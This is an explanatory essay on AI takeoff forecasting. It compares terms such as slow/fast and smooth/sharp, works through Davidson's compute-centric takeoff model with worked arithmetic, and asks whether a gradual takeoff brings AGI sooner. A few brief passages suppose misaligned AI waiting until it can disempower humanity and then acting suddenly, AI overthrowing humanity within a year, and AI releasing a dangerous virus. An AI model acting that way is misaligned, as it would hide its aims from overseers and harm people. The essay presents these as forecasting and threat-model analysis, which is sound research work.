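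- whether progress follows a predictable trend, which even smooth progress may not do if its pace varies
- whether developers can build models at every level of capability within a range

The commenter expects many of these to go together. For instance, if AI has to expand hardware production to keep improving, takeoff will take longer and the economy will change more along the way. If timelines are short, AI can keep improving through software alone, and nobody deliberately slows down, the commenter doesn't expect world output to grow by something like 25 percent a year before AI is very superhuman, though they are not very confident about this.

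Another participant doubted that duration needed its own term, since people could just say "smooth takeoff, long timelines". The commenter replied with an example in which those words are accurate but takeoff is short. Suppose that superintelligence requires only more computing power, but that the training run needs 1e34 operations (a 1 followed by 34 zeros). Early transformative AI needs 3e33, about a third as many. Developers might take many years to reach 3e33 operations, and then about one more year to reach 1e34.

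The second figure is about 3.3 times the first, so a gap of one year means that the largest training run grows about 3.3-fold a year. If growth is steady, then:

years until a level = log(operations needed / operations in the largest run today) / log(yearly growth factor)

duration of takeoff = log(1e34 / 3e33) / log(yearly growth factor)

The table uses an invented figure of 1e27 operations for today's largest run. A different figure would change the arrival dates but not the duration.

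| Operations needed: early transformative AI, then superintelligence | Yearly growth in the largest run | Years until early transformative AI | Years until superintelligence | Duration of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3e33, then 1e34 | 3.3-fold | 12.4 | 13.4 | 1 year |
| 3e28, then 1e29 | 3.3-fold | 2.8 | 3.8 | 1 year |
| 3e33, then 1e34 | 10-fold | 6.5 | 7.0 | 6 months |

Cutting both requirements by a factor of 100,000 brings AI almost ten years closer but doesn't change the length of takeoff, because the ratio between them stays the same. People who disagree about how much computation AI needs may therefore agree about how long takeoff will last. Faster growth in training computation shortens both the wait for AI and the takeoff, so a disagreement about growth affects both forecasts.

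The commenter chose these numbers to show that the combination is possible, not as estimates. The example assumes that capability rises smoothly with computation all the way to superintelligence, which is uncertain. But it shows that "smooth takeoff, long timelines" can describe a world in which people wait more than a decade and then have one year to react.

"Long" also depends on when someone makes the forecast. The commenter thought a smooth, short takeoff that ended in superintelligence before 2029 was pretty likely. Someone who had made the same forecast in 2000 would have had long timelines. Another participant wanted to reserve "long timelines" for forecasts of more than fifty years, or after 2100, because people outside AI don't think of five years as long.

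### The replacements compared

Raemon ran a poll on possible terms. When one commenter checked the results, "smooth" or "gradual" versus "sharp" or "abrupt" was ahead. The table compares the main candidates by the three properties of the curve.

| Words | Arrival date | Duration | Continuity | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow / fast | Listeners often infer it | Yes, in Bostrom's sense | Some speakers mean this | Which meaning the speaker has in mind |
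| Gradual / sudden | No | Suggested | Yes | Whether "gradual" promises time to react or only the absence of jumps |
| Smooth / sharp | No | No | Yes | How long takeoff lasts, and whether "sharp" means a jump or a bend |
| Soft / hard | No | Yes | Yes | What to call a takeoff that is quick but has no jumps |
| Continuous / discontinuous | No | No | Yes | How large a jump counts, and on what measure |
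| Months-long / years-long | No | Yes | No | Where takeoff starts and ends, and what happens in between |

Few people would take "smooth" and "sharp" to refer to dates. But when Raemon first suggested them, in a much earlier discussion, "sharp" meant that the curve changes shape at some point, which could be a bend without any jump in level. One commenter also thought that "soft", "smooth" and "gradual" still implied that ordinary people could keep track of events and stay in control, though the change might look very abrupt to them. Raemon agreed but did not want to fight over every connotation. He objected to "slow" and "fast" because he found them actively misleading.

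The word "hard" describes where capability grows as well as how quickly. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference page, defines a hard takeoff as a fast, abrupt and local increase in capability that takes minutes, days or months. "Local" means that one AI or project pulls ahead of the rest of the world. Somebody who expects many companies to reach superintelligence together within a month could reasonably say either that takeoff will be hard or that it won't, because it would be fast but not local.

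"Continuous" is more precise, though Raemon thought it had too many syllables for people to keep using it. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* lists "slow", "soft" and "gradual" as other names for the same group of views, so "continuous" is also mixed up with other terms. According to the page, the word does not have its mathematical meaning here, since even the capability of an AI in a hard takeoff could follow a mathematically continuous function.

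One commenter objected to all such pairs because a yes-or-no distinction gives too little information. "Slow" can mean more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. The commenter preferred to name a start and an end and then estimate the time between them. They were especially interested in the period from when senior government officials realize that AGI is approaching until AI systems are capable of taking over the world, because governments might take unprecedented action in that period. Others suggested stating the unit of time, as in "months-long takeoff".

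Some participants wanted different distinctions. One suggested asking whether "economic takeoff" would come before "atomic takeoff", which they defined as AI doing something physically transformative, such as releasing an extremely dangerous virus. They thought Christiano would answer "probably yes" and Yudkowsky "maybe". This question describes the dispute between the two better than "smooth" and "sharp" do, because both could accept a smooth rise in capability and still disagree about whether the economy would change first.

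### Usage in 2025 and 2026

Raemon's request did not end the use of "slow" and "fast", which CeSIA's textbook still used in a version from January 2026. The textbook describes continuity as a measure of surprise, so a very rapid rise can be continuous if it follows a predictable pattern. But it again ties speed to the shape of the curve, saying that slow takeoffs typically involve linear or exponential growth, while in fast ones the growth rate itself increases. An AI whose capability doubled every week would be growing exponentially, as in the textbook's slow takeoffs, but would improve about a thousandfold in ten weeks. If its first doubling instead took ten years and each later one took a little less time, its growth rate would be increasing, as in the textbook's fast takeoffs, but progress in the first decade would be slow.

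Researchers also still pair speed and continuity in passing. A comment on *Foom and Doom 1*, an essay about a possible new kind of AI, suggests that combining that AI with language models might "smooth out / slow down takeoff". It is unclear from the slash whether the writer means one effect or two.

Ajeya Cotra keeps "slow" and "fast" in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* (2026), but she defines what she is measuring. She finds the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" slippery, so she supposes instead that by mid-2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. On her "fast" view, within months, weeks or days of becoming vastly superhuman, AI develops technologies that would have taken people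 centuries. On her "slow" view, the world still becomes unrecognizable within years, which a reader who knew only the label could easily miss.

Thomas Larsen, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, calls "fast" and "slow" takeoff bad concepts in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*. He objects that people use them to imply other things without saying so, for example that in a slow takeoff the public will have become alert to AI or that AI will be much easier to make safe. He prefers to give dates for milestones, such as the automation of coding, of all AI research and of nearly the whole economy, or to give the time between them.

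One reply to Larsen accepted that the names were bad but defended the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress, which had been a main source of disagreement about AI safety for around ten years. The commenter thought that exchanging dates would turn an argument about how AI works into shallow forecasting. The objection is fair because two people can agree on both dates and still disagree about whether there will be a jump in between.

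Forecast dates can also mislead readers about duration. In Patel's interview *Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects AI to fully automate AI research and development around 2030 or 2031. His median date for AI that beats all humans on the job is around 2033. These dates are two or three years apart, but he says that once he saw the first milestone, he would probably expect the second within a year. He points out that the difference between two median dates need not equal the median time between the events.

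The time between two milestones' median dates can differ from the median gap between them. In an invented forecast with three equally likely scenarios, the first milestone arrives in 2029, 2031 or 2035, and the second in 2033, 2032 or 2036 respectively. The median dates are 2031 and 2033, two years apart. But the gaps are four years, one year and one year, so the median gap is one year. A forecaster who gives a date for each milestone therefore has to state the expected gap as well.

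## Davidson's model: from 20 percent of tasks to all of them

Tom Davidson avoided the argument over labels by estimating the time between two milestones that he defined himself. He did the research for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, and set out the main results in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). In his model, takeoff starts with 20%-AI, which could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, and ends with 100%-AI, which could readily automate all of them. He thought takeoff was about as likely as not to last less than three years. This and his other probabilities assume that AGI arrives by 2100, and he warned that new arguments or evidence could easily change them a great deal.

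### What AI "could readily automate"

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* counts any part of a job as cognitive if someone could in principle do it remotely or if it happens in the brain. For a plumber, that includes deciding which pipe to replace but not turning the wrench. Davidson weights each task by how much people earned from it in 2020. World output was about $100 trillion a year and roughly half went to workers, so 20%-AI could add about $10 trillion a year.

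"Readily" adds two conditions. Organizations must be able to profit from handing the task to AI, and they must be able to finish the necessary engineering and reorganization within a year if they make it a priority. Suppose an AI could process an insurer's claims once the insurer had spent eight months reorganizing its records, and the change would save money. Those tasks count even if the insurer never makes the change, but they wouldn't count if the reorganization would take three years. There must also be enough computing power for AI to replace everyone who does the task.

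### Capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff

AI's abilities and its effects can grow at different speeds because businesses may not use AI for everything it can do. An insurer, for example, might not automate its claims even though it could. Davidson calls the growth in abilities "capabilities takeoff" and the growth in effects "impact takeoff". He guessed that capabilities takeoff would take about three years, from 20%-AI to 100%-AI. If AI is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals people intend, he guessed that impact takeoff would take about ten years, from actually using AI for 20 percent of economic tasks to using it for more than 95 percent.

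He expected this delay partly because new technologies such as computers have typically taken decades to affect economic growth noticeably. He also thought that workers and organizations that AI is about to replace will try to block it, and that people will hesitate to hand over important decisions even to an AI they have good reason to trust. But Davidson held this view only weakly. A company might keep its best AI for internal research until it had a superhuman system and then release that system everywhere at once. Such a system might also be good at persuading regulators to let people use it.

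If AI is misaligned, Davidson expected impact takeoff to be faster than capabilities takeoff. He thought regulation and caution would limit AI's effects until the systems realized they could disempower humanity, and then the effects would come very suddenly. He gave about a 15 percent chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it first became able to disempower humanity. He didn't go higher because $3 trillion corresponds to only about 6 percent of cognitive tasks, and he thought AI would probably be able to do more than 85 percent of them before it could take over.

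Christiano's output test measures impact, so its result can differ from Davidson's main estimate for the same AI. The *Takeoff speeds report* calculates the ratio of each doubling time of world output to the next. Davidson counts a ratio of four or more as fast and a ratio of two or less as slow. He expected a couple of ratios of three or four during the transition, and put the chance of a ratio above eight at more than 20 percent.

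### Effective compute and the gap

The model assumes that an AI's abilities depend on how much effective compute its developers use to train it. Open Philanthropy's summary of the report gives the formula:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × computation per dollar × dollars spent on the training run

If better algorithms let developers get the same result with a tenth of the operations, effective compute rises tenfold without any new chips. Davidson measures effective compute as the number of operations developers would have needed with 2020 algorithms. His best guess was 1e36 operations for AGI and 1e32 for 20%-AI, a 10,000-fold gap. The largest training run at the time had used about 3e24 operations. The framework assumes that developers can reach AGI by improving and enlarging current kinds of system, without a new paradigm.

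The evidence for the size of the gap is weak, and it supports very different estimates. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's. Davidson guessed that it might take two more improvements of that size to get from 20%-AI to 100%-AI, which suggests a gap of roughly 100,000-fold. A comparison with human brains suggests a smaller gap. A brain that is 10 percent bigger goes with about five extra IQ points, so one that is ten times bigger might, by a very bold extrapolation, add 120 points. An AI model ten times larger might need 100 times as much training computation, which would make the gap 100-fold.

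The comparison with brains treats intelligence as a single scale, but machines can be very good at some tasks and poor at others. Davidson points out that people may have automated more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked in agriculture, with methods that were far from able to automate everything. AI could likewise automate 20 percent of tasks long before it could automate all of them.

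The definition of "readily", by contrast, suggests a smaller gap. Companies usually need years to reorganize a job so that a machine can do part of it, but the definition allows only one year. An AI that can take over a fifth of a job designed for one person may therefore have to be almost as capable as one that can take over all of it. Davidson considered anything from a tenfold to a 100-million-fold gap plausible. His figure of 10,000 is a compromise between rough analogies, so the model's estimates of duration are uncertain too.

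### How quickly AI crosses the gap

Davidson first estimated how long it would take to cross the gap if AI did none of the research. He assumed that investors "wake up" when AI can readily automate about 6 percent of tasks. After that, total spending on AI computation doubles about every three years, and the largest training run's share of that spending triples each year until it reaches a limit. Research budgets also rise, which improves chips and algorithms. In a simple version of the model, effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first, then about 2.5-fold once the largest run can no longer take a bigger share of the world's chips. At an average of about threefold a year, it takes eight years to grow 10,000-fold.

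The full simulation includes more bottlenecks, which raise the estimate to about 12 years. It also includes research done by AI, which then lowers the estimate to about five.

Automation speeds up research even if AI does only part of the work. If AI takes over a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and progress becomes at least 1/(1 − x) times as fast. AI could also do much more of the automated work than people did, but the remaining human tasks would limit how much this helped. Davidson's best guess for the maximum speedup was 1/(1 − x)³, so by his estimate automating half the tasks would make research between two and eight times as fast.

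Davidson also gives a simplified calculation that shows how this shortens takeoff. Let u be the share of tasks that AI can't yet do. Without automation, u falls at a constant speed of 1, so going from 0.8 to 0 takes 0.8 units of time. With automation, the speed is 1/u, and the time is:

0.8² / 2 = 0.32

Takeoff is therefore 2.5 times shorter, about the same as in the full simulation. In this calculation, much of the progress also comes near the end. AI masters the last fifth of the tasks in 0.02 units, a sixteenth of the whole takeoff. If takeoff lasted five years, that would be less than four months.

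Davidson then ran the simulation 10,000 times, drawing the inputs at random from ranges he found plausible. He rejected combinations that implied AI could already automate much more than it did, which lowered the median gap to about 2,000-fold. Some runs also made AI research easier to automate than the rest of the economy. The median takeoff fell to about three years, and 80 percent of the runs gave a takeoff of between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

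### Why a smooth rise can be fast

None of these runs included a jump in capability. The model assumes AI improves continuously as its inputs grow, so a short takeoff has to come from a small gap or rapid growth. Davidson expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year between 20%-AI and 100%-AI, and possibly 100-fold. If the yearly rate is steady, takeoff again lasts log(gap) / log(yearly growth factor) years.

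With tenfold growth a year, a 10,000-fold gap takes four years to cross, because 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000. With 100-fold growth a year, it takes two years. The table gives the duration for other gaps.

| Gap in effective compute | Growing 5-fold a year | Growing 10-fold a year | Growing 100-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.4 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| 100-fold | 2.9 years | 2 years | 1 year |
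| 10,000-fold | 5.7 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 100-million-fold | 11.4 years | 8 years | 4 years |

Growth of 100-fold a year is only about 9 percent a week, so developers could in principle train and study a system at every level along the way. Even at that rate, takeoff lasts less than a year only if the gap is below 100-fold. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, calculate takeoff time the same way. His middle estimates, a gap of about 3,000-fold and growth of about 20-fold a year, give roughly three years, and his extreme estimates give six months and 16 years.

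Davidson had reasons to expect rapid growth once AI could automate 20 percent of tasks in the economy. Algorithms were already improving quickly, and one estimate had their efficiency at image recognition doubling every ten months. Companies were spending only about $20 billion a year on AI software research, far less than the $10 trillion a year that AI at the 20 percent level could add. If one company moved a much larger share of the world's existing chips into a single training run, it could cross a small gap without waiting for new factories. Davidson also expected that by the time AI reached the 20 percent level, it would have made AI research progress about 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast.

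Even with no discontinuity, Davidson gave about a 15 percent chance to a takeoff of less than one year and about 60 percent to one of less than five. His overall figure for less than a year was 25 percent, and most of the difference came from possible jumps. Smooth progress therefore accounted for more than half of that 25 percent. He put the chance of a substantial discontinuity near human level at about 6 percent, using AI Impacts' threshold of ten years of progress at once.

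Davidson thought Christiano had made a good case that takeoff would be continuous, but not that it would therefore be slow. Astral Codex Ten compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden change in height from one millimetre to the next but is still too steep to ski down. Smooth progress so far doesn't settle how fast takeoff will be. For example, HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026) reports that MIT researchers studied thousands of real work tasks and found AI's abilities rising rapidly but steadily, which is evidence against jumps but compatible with a takeoff of one year or ten.

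Davidson made the argument more concrete in Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow* (2023). Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so a company that has just trained a model can run a huge number of copies. He estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with about 3e25 operations over four months, or 3e18 a second. GPT-4 needed about 1e12 operations to produce each token, a word or piece of a word. The same chips could produce about three million tokens a second, enough to work on 300,000 tasks at once at ten tokens a second each.

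He then imagined two more generations, each with ten times the parameters and training data of the last. Each generation would take 100 times as much computation to train but only ten times as much to run, so the number of tasks the company could run at once would grow tenfold each time, to about 30 million. If the second of these models were as good at AI research as an average OpenAI researcher, the company's research staff would in effect grow from hundreds to tens of millions. Davidson thought AI might then become able to overthrow humanity in less than a year, even if progress stayed continuous.

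A workforce 100,000 times larger would not make progress 100,000 times faster, because researchers get in each other's way and they need chips to run experiments. Alexander describes the sceptics' view that the first few thousand AI researchers would do all the work possible without new chips and the rest would sit idle. But Davidson's conclusion doesn't require nearly as much as a 100,000-fold speed-up. If algorithms double in efficiency every year and research becomes ten times as fast, a year brings ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement, unless further progress gets harder. The more important question is whether the need for experiments would prevent even a tenfold speed-up, and we can't answer that from the number of AI copies.

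### Changing the milestones

Davidson also estimated how long takeoff would last in AI research and development alone, from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of the tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. He gave quite different probabilities for the two versions.

| Takeoff lasts less than | Tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 10% |
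| 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% |

Davidson expected AI to automate AI research earlier than most other work. There is plenty of data for writing code, the work is mostly not physical, and AI researchers know their own tasks best and face few regulations in automating them. By the time AI can do 20 percent of tasks in the economy, it may already do 40 percent of AI research and be speeding up its own development. The period from 20 to 100 percent of tasks in the whole economy therefore starts when progress is already fast, while the same period for AI research also includes the slower years before that.

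For example, in a hypothetical scenario, AI can automate 20 percent of AI research in 2030 and all of it in 2035. It can automate 20 percent of the economy in 2033 and all of it in 2036. Takeoff in this scenario lasts five years if measured by AI research and three if measured by the whole economy.

The wording of a single milestone can matter as much. Planned Obsolescence has since warned that changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects it within a few years. It considers AI research fully automated when the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and lose less than 25 percent of its rate of progress. Davidson's standard depends on which human tasks AI could take over rather than on how fast AI improves without people.

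Bostrom measured takeoff from roughly the point where Davidson's measure ends. Davidson estimated that superintelligence would probably arrive less than a year after AGI unless people deliberately slowed down. This is separate from his median takeoff of three years, which covers the period from 20%-AI to AGI. Adding the two estimates gives up to four years from 20%-AI to superintelligence, though the sum is only a rough guide.

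Davidson thought the last stage would be so short because of calculations like this one, which Astral Codex Ten takes from him. Suppose 20,000 good researchers currently double the efficiency of AI software every two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years of work. By the time AGI exists, the easy improvements are gone and a doubling takes 100 times as much work, or four million researcher-years. If the developer can run 100 million AGIs, each as productive as a person, dividing the work among them gives about two weeks for the first doubling, though Davidson put it at about a month.

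The calculation assumes that the AGIs can divide the work between them and don't have to wait for experiments. Davidson accepted that waiting for experiments and months-long training runs might slow progress, but he still expected superintelligence within a year. He gave about a 65 percent chance to a temporary "software-only singularity", in which AGIs improve software faster and faster while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

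### How later data and critics changed the results

The simulation put the "wake-up" of investors at around 2034, a date that looked out of date within months. Alexander called it far too conservative in a 2023 review, and also doubted that there would be a single wake-up, since investment was rising gradually.

*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* later reran the model with figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, because physical computation in training runs was growing four- to fivefold and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient. The original interactive model had assumed about 2.5-fold a year. Davidson had already put the rate over the previous decade at about tenfold in his slides, so the 12-fold figure was less surprising than it looks next to the model's assumption.

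The new growth rates alone moved the predicted date of full automation from about 2040 to late 2034. The rerun also assumed that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, which lowered the requirement for full automation from 1e36 operations to about 2e32. With both changes, the predicted date was late 2028, and the average over several scenarios was about 2030. The 2.5 percent estimate is weak, since the rerun's author considered anything from 1 to 10 percent plausible and found the figure hard to check against data.

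These changes affected the arrival date much more than the size of the gap, which stayed at 10,000-fold in the central scenario. Growth of 12-fold a year would cross that gap in about 3.7 years without help from AI. In the rerun's central scenario, AI could automate 20 percent of AI research by the end of 2026 and all of it by the end of 2028, so takeoff lasts about two years. The author nevertheless called the climb from current systems to AGI "slow" and the step from AGI to superintelligence "fast". About three-quarters of the growth across the year before full automation and the year after it came in the year after.

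Other critics thought the dates should be later than the original model predicted. Kannegieter, who reviewed the report and presented the results to Davidson, gave five arguments for this. Davidson himself listed evidence for a longer takeoff. AI took decades to get from beginner to champion level in chess, Go and checkers, which should make people sceptical of any model in which it crosses the human range in most valuable work in under ten years. But he suggested that the range between paid professionals, which matters more for automation, might take much less time to cross.

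The model's structure also affects its results in ways that are easy to miss. The code spaces out every level of automation according to the gap between the requirements for 20 and 100 percent. Raising the AGI requirement from 1e36 to 1e39 operations, while leaving the requirement for 20%-AI at 1e32, therefore lowers the requirement for automating 5 percent of tasks about twelvefold. Investors then wake up about two and a half years sooner, even though the only change was to make the hardest tasks harder.

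Davidson also did not properly model why companies invest, and assumed one growth rate for investment before the wake-up and another after it. *GATE* (2025), a later model from Epoch AI, calculates investment from the returns that automation would bring and includes the costs of expanding quickly. Greenblatt, in *GATE review*, thought it better modelled how companies earn money from AI and spend it on new chip factories. However, Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* reports that with the default settings, investment in AI development immediately reaches 20 percent of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI called this unrealistic and advised people to use the model to understand how the parts of the economy interact, not to make precise predictions.

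## Does a slower takeoff bring AGI sooner or later?

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* says that the easier AGI is to develop, the faster takeoff will be. Easier AGI also arrives sooner, so a fast takeoff goes with an early AGI. But the paper also says that, for any fixed level of AGI difficulty, a slower takeoff means an earlier AGI. When Davidson shortened takeoff by two years in his model without changing how hard AGI was to develop, 100%-AI was delayed by three years.

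A faster takeoff can go with either earlier or later AGI, depending on which worlds we compare. If AGI is easier to build in some worlds than in others, the easier worlds tend to have a faster takeoff and earlier AGI. If AGI is equally hard in all of them but AI becomes useful to researchers at different times, the worlds where it becomes useful later tend to have a faster takeoff and later AGI.

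### Why useful early systems bring AGI forward

The 2022 LessWrong post *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* sets out the fixed-difficulty argument. It uses "gradual" and "sudden" for "slow" and "fast", and starts from Christiano's output test. It also offers a version of the test that replaces world output with AI capability, so that takeoff is gradual if capability doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. The result then depends on how capability is measured, since a doubling on one scale may be a 10 percent rise on another.

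The gradual and sudden paths differ in what AI can do before it reaches the threshold for explosive growth, such as the level at which it can improve itself. On the gradual path, AI is already useful before the threshold. It speeds up AI research directly, and it earns money, which attracts more funding, talent and computing power. It also replaces workers in other jobs, some of whom can move into AI development. The resulting improvements make AI more useful, and the cycle repeats. On the sudden path, AI is of little use until it reaches the threshold, so people do nearly all the research at the old pace and AGI probably takes longer.

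The *Takeoff speeds report* says one reason to care about takeoff speed is that, if AGI is equally hard either way, a faster takeoff gives people more time before AGI.

The 2022 post illustrates the argument with a graph, suggested by Rob Kirk, of the pace of AI research over time. The area under the line up to any date is the total progress by then, and AGI of a given difficulty requires a given area. The line for a sudden takeoff is lower because AI adds little to research before the threshold, so it takes longer to reach the required area.

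For example, suppose AGI requires 30 units of progress and human researchers make one unit a year. Without help from AI, they need 30 years. If AI doubles their pace after year 10, they make the first 10 units by then and the other 20 over the next 10 years, so AGI arrives in year 20.

The post calls the picture very loose, and it is easy to misread because drawings of takeoff often put capability on the vertical axis instead of the pace of research. The area under a capability curve doesn't measure how much research people have done. The comparison also depends on both paths needing the same total amount of research. If the sudden path needed less, AGI could arrive earlier on it even though research was slower.

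People can still expect a gradual takeoff and a late AGI. The post suggests they probably think each improvement in AI is hard to make, which would make takeoff gradual and delay AGI. Others may expect a sudden takeoff soon because they think the threshold is so low that AI will cross it before it is useful enough for businesses to adopt widely. The two groups disagree about how hard AGI is, so a claim that assumes AGI is equally hard in both cases doesn't contradict either of them.

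### Both answers from one toy model

A simple model with invented numbers produces both of Davidson's results. Its unit of progress is what researchers achieve in a year without much help from AI.

- D is the amount of progress that AGI requires.
- s is the level of progress at which AI starts to speed up research.
- m is the pace of research after that, in units a year.

Researchers reach level s in year s, because they make one unit a year until then. Takeoff is the climb from s to D. If L is the length of takeoff in years and T is the year AGI arrives, then:

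L = (D − s) / m

T = s + L = D − (m − 1)L

Substituting s = D − mL gives the last expression. If D and m are fixed, each extra year of takeoff brings AGI forward by m − 1 years. If s is fixed instead, each extra year of takeoff delays AGI by a year, because T = s + L.

| Case | D | s | m | Takeoff lasts | AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 | 20 | 2.5 | 4 years | Year 24 |
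| AI becomes useful later | 30 | 25 | 2.5 | 2 years | Year 27 |
| AGI is easier | 25 | 20 | 2.5 | 2 years | Year 22 |
| AI helps research more | 30 | 20 | 5 | 2 years | Year 22 |

Each change halves the length of takeoff. If AI becomes useful only at level 25, researchers make five more units of progress at the old pace, which takes five years instead of two, so AGI comes three years later. People then have five more years before takeoff but two fewer during it. If AGI is easier instead, researchers don't need the last five units, and AGI comes two years sooner.

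In the bottom row of the table, AGI requires 30 units, as in the starting case, but AI is a better researcher, so takeoff is shorter and AGI arrives two years earlier. A faster takeoff therefore doesn't always mean a later AGI, even if the difficulty of AGI is fixed. Whether AGI arrives sooner or later depends on why takeoff is shorter.

Davidson's result pairs a three-year delay with a takeoff two years shorter, a ratio of 1.5. The toy model gives that ratio only if m is 2.5, so the table uses that value. In his simulations, automation also makes takeoff about 2.5 times shorter. This match is only a consistency check, because in his model AI's contribution grows gradually and investment changes along the way, whereas the toy model has a single change of pace.

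### How much early systems matter in Davidson's model

Open Philanthropy's earlier model, Bio Anchors, forecast when training runs would be large enough for transformative AI, but it left out the help that weaker AI systems would give researchers. Davidson's model includes that help. The summary of his report compares the two models' dates for three estimates of how many operations AGI requires with 2020 algorithms.

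| Operations needed for AGI | Gap between 20%-AI and AGI | Bio Anchors | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e33 | 1,000-fold | 2043 | 2038 |
| 1e36 | 10,000-fold | 2050 | 2044 |
| 1e39 | 1,000,000-fold | 2062 | 2050 |

Davidson attributes about six years of the shift to work done by pre-AGI systems, and about two years to faster growth in spending on training runs. Other changes to the model push the dates later. The comparison understates the total shift because the Bio Anchors dates are for transformative AI, which is easier to reach than automating all cognitive tasks.

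The requirement for AGI rises a million-fold from the top row to the bottom, but Davidson's date for AGI is only 12 years later. This is partly because the requirement for AI that can automate 20 percent of tasks rises only a thousandfold, from 1e30 to 1e33 operations, so such AI can begin to help while AGI is still far off. If the gap between the two requirements had stayed at 1,000-fold, the delay would have been longer.

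Davidson thinks AGI will probably arrive before 2060 unless both the AGI requirement is high and the gap is narrow. If the gap were wide, AI that adds trillions of dollars to the economy or notably speeds up research could arrive decades before 2060, and the extra investment and automated research would bring AGI soon afterwards. He used to give more weight to the idea that the last 10 percent of tasks would delay AGI, but he came to think that AI able to do the other 90 percent would speed up research and attract enough money that the rest wouldn't take long.

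So a forecaster who accepts this framework but expects AGI in 2070 should probably expect AI to remain of limited use for decades and then improve quickly. Davidson allows for exceptions. For instance, research might bring poor returns, or AI might be valuable in the wider economy but not much use in AI research.

### What "all else equal" leaves open

The 2022 post was originally titled "Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines", and stated near the top that this was true "all else being equal". One commenter called the title very misleading, because it is consistent to expect an explosive takeoff next week, or a gradual one between 2150 and 2200. The author agreed and changed the title to specify a fixed AGI difficulty.

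The commenter also thought "all else being equal" might be poorly defined, because a gradual and a sudden takeoff differ in many ways and it is unclear which of them ought to be equal. The commenter gave three candidates, and each has a different effect in the toy model:

- If total research effort per year is the same on both paths, including work by AI, then AI only replaces human effort. The pace stays at one unit a year, and AGI arrives in year D however long takeoff lasts.
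- If only human research effort is the same, AI adds to it. Then m is above 1, and a longer takeoff brings AGI forward.
- If people follow the same rule for deciding how much to invest, they will put more money into AI when it becomes more useful. Then m is higher still.

The post's full argument relies on investors responding in this way, since more funding and talent are part of the cycle it describes.

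Another commenter argued that holding the difficulty fixed was still not enough, and gave two ways to set up the comparison. One starts by assuming that AGI would arrive in 20 years on both paths. Useful early systems then bring it forward on the gradual path, perhaps to year 10.

Suppose instead that a halfway milestone, an AI half as difficult to build as AGI, would arrive in year 20 on both paths. On the sudden path, AGI follows immediately, also in year 20. On the gradual path, AGI would follow ten years later, in year 30, but early systems bring the halfway milestone forward to year 10 and AGI to year 25, which is still five years later than on the sudden path.

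The numbers in this example are odd because the second half takes 15 years instead of ten, even though AI is helping more. This happens because the halfway milestone arrives ten years earlier but AGI arrives only five years earlier. If the second half still took ten years, both paths would reach AGI in year 20. The example works if early systems bring the halfway milestone forward by only five years and the second half still takes ten. AGI then arrives in year 25, later than on the sudden path.

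A bigger problem is that the post doesn't define "difficulty". On the commenter's sudden path, AI covers the whole second half of the difficulty at once. If difficulty means the amount of research that AGI requires, as in the area picture, this is impossible at any finite pace. If it means a level of capability, the sudden path may need less research, so AGI can arrive earlier for the same reason as in the "AGI is easier" row. The objection is weaker against Davidson's version, because he defines difficulty as the effective compute needed to train AGI.

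Davidson's finding that a shorter takeoff delays AGI also assumes that takeoff is shorter because the gap between 20%-AI and AGI is narrower, while the requirement for AGI stays the same. Other causes of a shorter takeoff can bring AGI sooner. For example, he assumed that algorithms for training AGI double in efficiency every 2.5 years. If he had assumed faster gains, takeoff would be faster and AGI would arrive two to five years sooner, though AGI would be just as hard.

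Delays in putting AI to use, which Davidson's model leaves out, would make takeoff slower and AGI later. If companies took longer to use new AI systems in research, those systems would speed up research less. In the toy model, lowering m from 2.5 to 2 lengthens takeoff from four years to five and moves AGI from year 24 to year 25. A government that slowed takeoff by restricting automated AI research would therefore delay AGI too. The fixed-difficulty argument does not show that such a policy would make AGI arrive sooner.

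Anyone who draws takeoff curves has to make a similar choice about what to hold fixed. In a debate with Christiano about takeoff, Yudkowsky said that the slow curve should start rising shortly before the fast one peaks, and should peak later. A graph in Astral Codex Ten instead shows the slow curve above the fast one throughout. Neither picture is evidence about which path comes first, because the order depends on how the artist lines up the curves.

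### Saturated investment and AGI tomorrow

Another objection in the comments is that if AI companies on the sudden path already have all the resources they can use effectively, more funding won't speed them up, so a gradual takeoff won't bring AGI forward. This is correct if the limit applies to every kind of resource, including research done by AI, because m is then 1. But companies might have as much money and as many people as they can use and still benefit from AI systems that do research better or faster. If saturated funding lowers m from 2.5 to 1.5, for example, changing s from 20 to 25 still delays AGI by about 1.7 years, instead of three.

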